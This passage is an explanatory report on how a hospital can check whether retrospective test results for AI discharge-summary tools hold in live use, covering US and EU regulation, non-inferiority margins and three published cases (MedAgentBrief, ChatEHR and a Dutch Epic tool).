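Small changes in what the tool does could affect whether it counts as a device. A draft that repeats the radiologist's report of Mrs Hall's nodule uses medical information, but software that measured the nodule on the scan would be a device. Software that gives recommendations to patients or their carers also meets the definition, although FDA doesn't enforce its requirements for every low-risk product. A summary that an emergency team needs for an urgent decision would probably fail the fourth condition, because FDA considers users unlikely to have time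 to check it then.

For ordinary discharges, the exemption depends on a doctor being able to check the draft. The agency recommends that software identify its inputs, describe how developers validated it, and warn users about missing data. Links to source notes would help too. But doctors who can check a draft don't always do so, as the abbreviations they missed in the paediatric trial show. If the tool isn't a device, the agency doesn't review it before sale, so the hospital's own monitoring may be the main protection against such errors.

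European law may treat the same tool differently. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since 2021, whether software counts as a device depends on the purpose its maker intends. Software that only stores, transmits or searches records generally isn't a device, but software intended to help with diagnosis or treatment is. A maker could say its tool only prepares paperwork, but that is harder to argue for a chart summary that selects findings for a doctor to act on.

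If software is a medical device and informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment, the regulation places it in class IIa or higher. An independent body must assess it before sale, and the maker must keep collecting evidence on its performance afterwards. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, also classes AI in such devices as high-risk and requires organisations that use it to monitor how it operates, although these duties take effect later than most of the Act.

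US rules for health record software are becoming looser. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) runs the voluntary federal certification programme for this software. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), since January 2025 certified software with a predictive tool has had to give users 31 pieces of information about the tool, including its intended patients, known risks, validation performance and how the developer would monitor it. Developers also had to manage the tool's risks. The essay's examples are sepsis alerts and readmission scores, and it is less clear how far the duty extended to summaries.

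ONC's new rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), takes effect on 27 December 2026, apart from a few amendments that start on 1 January. ONC had proposed removing 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria, but the final version removes only 14 (Vaidya, 2026, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*). It does drop the requirement for these AI "model cards", according to *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026).

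Suppliers can still provide the information, and a hospital can require it as a condition of purchase. Northfield's contract should require notice of any change to the model, its instructions or its document retrieval, with enough time to rerun the reference set before the change reaches patients. It should also give the hospital the right to keep every draft for its reviewers and to stay on the old version if the new one does worse.

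## What would show that findings transfer, with three cases

Northfield now has a live error rate to compare with the 5% from its retrospective test. The finding transfers if the live rate exceeds 5% by no more than an agreed margin.

### What the comparison needs

To claim that its finding has transferred, Northfield needs:

1. the same version of the tool in the test and in live use
2. the same measure, such as the share of drafts with a serious error
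3. raters who are equally strict and have the same information
4. a random or consecutive sample of live summaries
5. a margin fixed in advance
6. follow-up long enough to include a change of model

Tools often change so much after a first trial that the early scores no longer apply to them. In Stanford's 2024 pilot of shift summaries for nurses, only one in eight drafts was usable, and Shah and colleagues report that the prompt and its input needed significant refinement. A good score for a later version would not show whether the pilot's result transferred, because the two scores would come from different tools.

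Northfield has to start with one version of the model, so that an update can't explain any difference it finds. It also needs to follow up across a model change, because the supplier will eventually replace the model, and a finding that holds for three months is of little use to a hospital that plans to keep the tool for years. After a change, Northfield should treat the new version as untested, rerun its reference set, and then compare the next live ratings with the result.

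Raters are harder to keep constant than software. Northfield could mix drafts from the retrospective test with live ones, shift the dates in both sets of records, and have the same physicians rate them all in one month. Physicians who have become stricter since the test would then be equally strict with both sets of drafts.

If the patients have changed, Northfield has two rates to compare. In the earlier case-mix example, the finding held for short stays but not for the hospital as a whole. Northfield should report both results but base its decision about the tool on the overall rate, because that rate reflects all the patients it treats.

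The margin is a clinical judgement. At 400 discharges a week, a margin of three percentage points means accepting up to 12 more drafts with a serious error each week. Physicians should fix the margin before anyone sees the live results, because it's easy to pick a convenient one afterwards. In the UCSF discharge study, the model's overall quality could have been about a quarter of a point below the physicians', so the model would have counted as non-inferior with a margin of 0.3 points but not with a margin of 0.2.

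The London study used such a margin to compare AI with clinicians, as did *Quality and efficiency of integrating customised large language model-generated summaries*, an earlier Dutch study of 50 patient records. A hospital can use the same method to compare an AI tool's performance in testing with its performance in live use.

### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

As in the UCSF comparison, a non-significant difference may only mean that the study was small. Here are three possible results for Northfield, with a margin of three points:

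| Serious errors in test | Serious errors in live use | Change, with 95% interval (points) | Significant? | Transfer shown? |
|---:|---:|---:|---|---|
| 5 of 100 | 6 of 100 | +1.0 (−5.3 to +7.3) | No | No |
| 50 of 1,000 | 55 of 1,000 | +0.5 (−1.5 to +2.5) | No | Yes |
| 250 of 5,000 | 325 of 5,000 | +1.5 (+0.6 to +2.4) | Yes | Yes |

With 100 ratings in each period, the difference is far from significant, but the live rate could be more than twice the test rate. With 5,000 in each, the tool has almost certainly become slightly worse, but the rise is too small to matter by Northfield's standard. Transfer should be judged by whether the whole interval lies below the margin.

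If the true rate stays at 5%, Northfield needs about 830 ratings from the test and another 830 from live use to have an 80% chance of showing this. At 50 ratings a week, collecting the live ratings would take about 17 weeks. With a wider margin of five points, Northfield would need about 300 ratings from each period.

A small retrospective test limits what a hospital can show about transfer. If five of 100 test cases had serious errors, the estimated rate of 5% is uncertain by about four percentage points either way. Even with unlimited live ratings, Northfield couldn't show that the rate had risen by less than three points unless the tool did better in live use than in the test. Many published comparisons have about 100 cases or fewer, so a hospital that wants to check transfer needs to plan a larger test from the start.

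### Designs from weakest to strongest

| Design | What Northfield would compare | Main remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated studies | Another hospital's test and its own live results | Tool, patients, measure and raters all differ |
| Same tool, different measures | Error rate in the test and approval in live use | The two measures may not move together |
| Silent trial | Test drafts and hidden live drafts | Nobody has used the drafts |
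| Before and after release | The same ratings in both periods | Something else may have changed |
| Staggered release in random order | Wards with the tool and wards still waiting | There may be too few wards |
| Randomised release | Stays with and without a draft in the same weeks | Doctors may carry habits from one group to the other |

A silent trial is a good way to test whether draft quality transfers. Northfield can run the tested version on the live feed, and the original reviewers can rate the hidden drafts with the original form. If the error rate rises, the likely cause is a difference in the patients or the data, and the hospital finds out before any doctor relies on a draft.

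A comparison before and after release also covers what doctors do with the drafts, but it can't separate the tool's effect from other changes at the hospital. Suppose Northfield introduces the tool in December, and serious errors in signed summaries rise from 4% to 7%. The tool could have caused the increase, or doctors may have had less time because influenza filled the wards. If Northfield had released the tool ward by ward in random order, the wards still waiting for it would have faced the same rush, and a similar rise in errors there would point to the workload.

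Random assignment of individual stays gives a more direct comparison. A silent trial can check a level, such as Northfield's 5%, but random assignment is better suited to a difference, such as the London finding that doctors would have signed 22 percentage points more of the AI summaries than of the clinicians' own. To check that difference, a hospital could provide drafts for a random half of stays and have blinded reviewers rate all the signed summaries. If the AI-assisted summaries came out five points ahead, with an interval from one to nine, the tool would be worth having, but the 22-point advantage would not have transferred.

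A randomised trial can show that a tool works in live use, but without an earlier retrospective test of the same tool, it can't show whether retrospective tests predict live results. Other hospitals need to know this before they rely on a retrospective test.

### Three tools graded

Stanford has published early and later results for two summary tools, MedAgentBrief and ChatEHR. A Dutch research group has published a blinded test and a live pilot of what is probably the same tool. None of the three cases meets every requirement.

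| Requirement | MedAgentBrief | ChatEHR | Dutch tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same version | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Same measure | No | Yes | No |
| Comparable raters | No | Yes, one automated judge | No |
| Random or consecutive live sample | No, voluntary ratings | Probably, 10% of sessions | Results on use, not quality |
| Margin fixed in advance | None reported | None reported | None reported |
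| Follow-up across a model change | None reported in 10 weeks | Unclear | None reported in 9 weeks |

### MedAgentBrief

Grolleau and colleagues first tested MedAgentBrief on 30 patients with hospital stays of 2 to 14 days. The tool drafts a summary from the admission note and the last progress note, revises it with each of the other notes in date order, and then checks for unsupported claims. With GPT-4o, its summaries contained 65% of the 90 key facts physicians had chosen, compared with 48% when GPT-4o wrote the summary from a single prompt.

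The live pilot used a different model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Grolleau and colleagues had tested that model too, but they plot its score without printing the number. The labels on the chart's scale stop at 65, so the score was probably not far above GPT-4o's. They list the model as a preview release, while accounts of the pilot say only "Gemini 2.5 Pro", so the live version may have been a later one.

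The input also changed. The test included notes by dietitians, occupational therapists and speech therapists, who wrote roughly three of the 12 progress notes for a typical patient. In the pilot, the tool received only physicians' notes.

Stanford University's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026) describes the pilot, which ran for ten weeks from August 2025 on a 24-bed unit with 11 physicians. The physicians used the AI text in 57% of 384 discharges and gave feedback on 100 summaries. They reported omissions in 25% of these, inaccuracies in 20% and hallucinations in 2%, and saw no potential for harm in 88%.

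The 25% and the offline score measure different things. If GPT-4o had missed 35% of the key facts at random, about 73% of its summaries would have lacked at least one of their three facts, but the difference between 73% and 25% doesn't mean the tool improved that much before the pilot. One key fact was that a patient went home on treatment to prevent blood clots, with anaemia at a haemoglobin of 9. A draft that mentioned only the treatment would fail that item, but a busy physician might not think the missing haemoglobin worth reporting.

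The rates of false statements aren't comparable either, though they look closer. In the offline test, summaries contradicted 10% to 25% of the key facts, depending on the model and method, whereas 20% of the pilot's summaries contained an inaccuracy of any kind. GPT-4o's offline contradiction rates can't be used in place of Gemini's, because the multi-step method reduced contradictions for some models but made no difference, or slightly increased them, for others.

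Some omissions in live use, such as events after the overnight draft, could hardly have occurred in the test because it used complete notes. Others could occur in either setting, and TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing* mentions three: plans for stable long-term conditions, doubts about the diagnosis, and details that needed more emphasis. A count of each type would have shown how much of the problem came from timing.

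The live ratings were voluntary, and physicians rated 40% of the summaries they had used but only 7% of those they hadn't. Physicians may have ignored some drafts because the drafts were poor, in which case the ratings make the tool look better than it is. With 284 discharges unrated, the share of summaries with no potential for harm could be anywhere from 23% (88 of 384) to 97% (372 of 384). The true figure is probably closer to 97%, since a physician who saw a dangerous draft had good reason to report it, but this can't be confirmed from the ratings alone.

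Only one summary got a rating of likely moderate harm. That summary said a patient had switched from intravenous to oral antibiotics, but left out that the patient had finished a nine-day course of treatment and was taking the tablets to prevent an unrelated infection. A doctor reading it later might think the original infection still needed treatment. (Stanford University reports 21 summaries with potential for mild harm, but the number should be 11, because 21 would bring the total to 110 ratings for 100 summaries.)

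Two independent investigators decided that this summary posed no risk. They may have been right, but a hospital would count one such case if it relied on the treating physician and none if it relied on the investigators. Even if the 100 summaries had been a random sample, one case would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%.

The team could check one of the physicians' impressions, the time saved, against data. According to Stanford University, the physicians thought the tool saved more than ten minutes per summary, but the record system's logs showed three minutes at most. TechTarget reports that nearly a third estimated a saving of more than 15 minutes, although the logs had shown a median of 10.7 minutes spent per summary before the pilot. The logs may miss time that doctors spent reading notes elsewhere in the record, so the physicians may have been less wrong than this suggests.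 Still, favourable opinions from the same 11 people are a weak substitute for an independent check of the drafts.

Grolleau and colleagues had planned a pilot that would have come much closer to testing transfer. Treating doctors would have named a few critical facts for each patient, and the panel of language models would have checked the live drafts for those facts, as in the offline test. The published results rely on physicians' reports of errors and harm instead.

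If Stanford kept the drafts, it could still run that check on a random sample. This time, an independent physician should choose the key facts from the patient's record rather than the signed summary. More than half of the signed summaries include AI text, so they may omit the same facts as the drafts, and a list of key facts taken from them would miss those omissions.

MedAgentBrief stayed in routine use for six months after the pilot, but the published ratings cover only the pilot. Stanford turned the tool off in April 2026, ahead of its record-system supplier's release of a similar one. The pilot's results don't apply to the replacement. Grolleau says the researchers plan to develop a way to evaluate suppliers' tools.

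### ChatEHR

ChatEHR has the best match between early and later measurements. Shah and colleagues ran the same automated check on summaries from July 2025, before the general release, and from the 12 weeks after it:

| | July 2025 | September to December 2025 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Summaries checked | 447 | 719 |
| Unsupported claims per summary | 2.49 | 2.33 |
| Hallucinations per summary | 0.74 | 0.73 |
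| Inaccuracies per summary | 1.75 | 1.60 |
| Summaries with at most one unsupported claim | 44% | 50% |

The software cut each summary into passages of about 500 characters and retrieved up to 200 similar passages from the patient's record. Gemini 2.5 Pro then judged whether the record supported the summary. Shah and colleagues give no figure for how often clinicians agreed with this version of the check, so the true number of errors could be quite different. The comparison between periods is more reliable than either count, but it doesn't cover omissions.

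The share of summaries with at most one unsupported claim rose by six percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 0 to 12 if the summaries are independent. They probably aren't entirely independent, because one user may request several summaries of the same record. The interval should therefore be somewhat wider, and the improvement could be due to chance.

The evidence against a large decline is stronger. Suppose Stanford had decided in advance to tolerate an average increase of 0.5 unsupported claims per summary. The interval would reach that margin only if the counts had a standard deviation of about 5.6, more than twice their average, which seems unlikely. The result would probably have stayed within the margin, although a margin chosen now can't replace one set before the data came in.

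The live sample is also much better than MedAgentBrief's, because Stanford checked 10% of sessions whether or not the user had left feedback. Use had grown from about 150 people in the pilot to 1,075, so the result is some reassurance that quality doesn't collapse when a tool spreads beyond its first enthusiasts.

But several things may have changed along with the users. During the pilot, the team added data sources, including records from other health systems, and it isn't clear whether all of them were in place by July. Shah and colleagues don't say which of ChatEHR's models wrote the summaries in either period, or how long the summaries were. If later users asked for shorter summaries, errors per summary could fall while the share of false claims stayed the same.

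Stanford could separate these effects by publishing the rate per 1,000 words for each model and week. Readers could then see any sudden change in one model's rate and whether a model was replaced during the follow-up.

User feedback doesn't help with the comparison, partly because there are no matching approval rates from before the release. After the release, about 5% of users rated answers, and two-thirds of their ratings were positive. For summaries of a patient's history, approval was 67.3% when users asked for a summary and 77.3% when they phrased the request as a question. If more users switched to questions, approval might rise even if the tool didn't improve.

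The larger gap is that both samples come from live use, so neither gives a retrospective result. Before the pilot ended, the team tested three versions of the chat's standing instructions on ten patients' records. A physician scored 150 answers to questions about diagnosis, clinical findings and treatment plans, and the team kept the version with the highest total. That test didn't measure unsupported claims in summaries. ChatEHR therefore provides evidence that pilot results can hold after wide release, but none about whether a retrospective result holds in live use.

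Stanford could fill that gap with its existing tools. It could have ChatEHR summarise a few hundred past records in response to requests copied from the live logs, then run the same check on the summaries. Because the requests would be realistic, any remaining difference from the live rate would more likely come from the patients or the data.

### The Dutch hospital tool

The Dutch case has the largest blinded test of the three. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* evaluated Epic's Drafted Hospital Course tool with GPT-4o at the University Medical Centre Groningen. Both reviewers trusted the AI summary for routine use in 85.3% of the 292 cases, compared with 95.5% for the physician's. Both rejected the AI summary in nine cases and the physician's in none.

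The tool wasn't yet in routine use, and the researchers disabled editing to judge the unedited drafts. In the live version, doctors have to review and edit the text. The hospital can't choose or replace the model, because Epic controls it, and the prompt is proprietary. Groningen would therefore depend on its supplier to know whether the live version still matched the tested one.

The blinded test may also have been easier than live use. The hospital discharged 1,065 patients during the study week, but only 300 had a finished physician's letter, and the researchers couldn't check whether those patients were typical. Letters for complicated patients may well take longer to finish. The study also excluded six cases (2%) in which the tool failed to produce a summary. In live use, these would count as failures, because the doctor would have no draft to edit.

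Reviewers saw the summaries without the patients' records, much as a family doctor would, which makes the high scores for correctness hard to interpret. A reviewer could notice that two summaries disagreed, or that a statement made no medical sense, but couldn't detect a plausible but wrong creatinine value if the other summary didn't mention creatinine. The absence of reported hallucinations is therefore weak evidence that there were none.

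Omissions were easier to notice. The AI summaries averaged 124 words, compared with 204 for the physicians' summaries. Twenty of the AI summaries scored 2 or less out of 5 for completeness. Of those, ten lacked part of the clinical course and nine lacked a management plan. A live study could check whether doctors add the missing material before they sign.

*Phase 1 Implementation of LLM-generated Discharge Summaries showing high Adoption* (Nadalini, Mehri and colleagues, 2026) reports on a live pilot at a Dutch academic hospital. Over nine weeks, 21 residents and four physician assistants generated 379 summaries. They copied AI text in 58.5% of admissions, and the researchers could trace it in 29.1% of the final letters.

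The pilot probably used the same tool, because most of its authors also worked on the blinded study, which included plans for follow-up research on editing. But the pilot's abstract names neither the product nor the model, so it is unconfirmed whether both studies used the same version.

The gap between copying and traceable text may exist because doctors rewrote the drafts so thoroughly that the software no longer recognised them, or because they copied the text for reference and then deleted it. Heavy rewriting may mean that the drafts were poor, but a doctor may also find a draft useful as an outline and keep none of its wording. The two percentages can't distinguish these cases, and neither measures quality.

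We also can't compare the 29.1% with the 85.3% of summaries that both reviewers trusted. Reviewers in the blinded test judged whether a finished text was good enough to use, while doctors in the pilot decided whether a draft was worth using for their own patient when they could also write the letter themselves. A doctor might trust a draft and still prefer their own version.

In the survey, 86.9% of users reported spending less time on documentation and 91.3% said they wanted to continue. These percentages are consistent with a group of 23 respondents, so each person accounts for more than four percentage points. Nadalini and colleagues acknowledge that time is still difficult to measure accurately, and Stanford's logs are a reason not to rely on users' estimates.

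Two studies by the Groningen group suggest that trust can differ even between retrospective tests. In the earlier study, clinicians trusted AI and physician summaries about equally, although they could usually tell which was which. In the larger study, clinicians trusted the AI summaries less. This doesn't count as a failed replication, because the tools and cases differed, but it shows why a trust score from one tool can't serve as the baseline for another.

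To compare the blinded test with live use, the group could take a random sample of live drafts, along with the letters that doctors signed, and ask the original eight reviewers the same trust question about both. Their answers would show whether the drafts still score 85.3% and whether editing brings the letters up to the physicians' 95.5%. For at least some cases, the reviewers would also need the patients' records to find errors that sound plausible.
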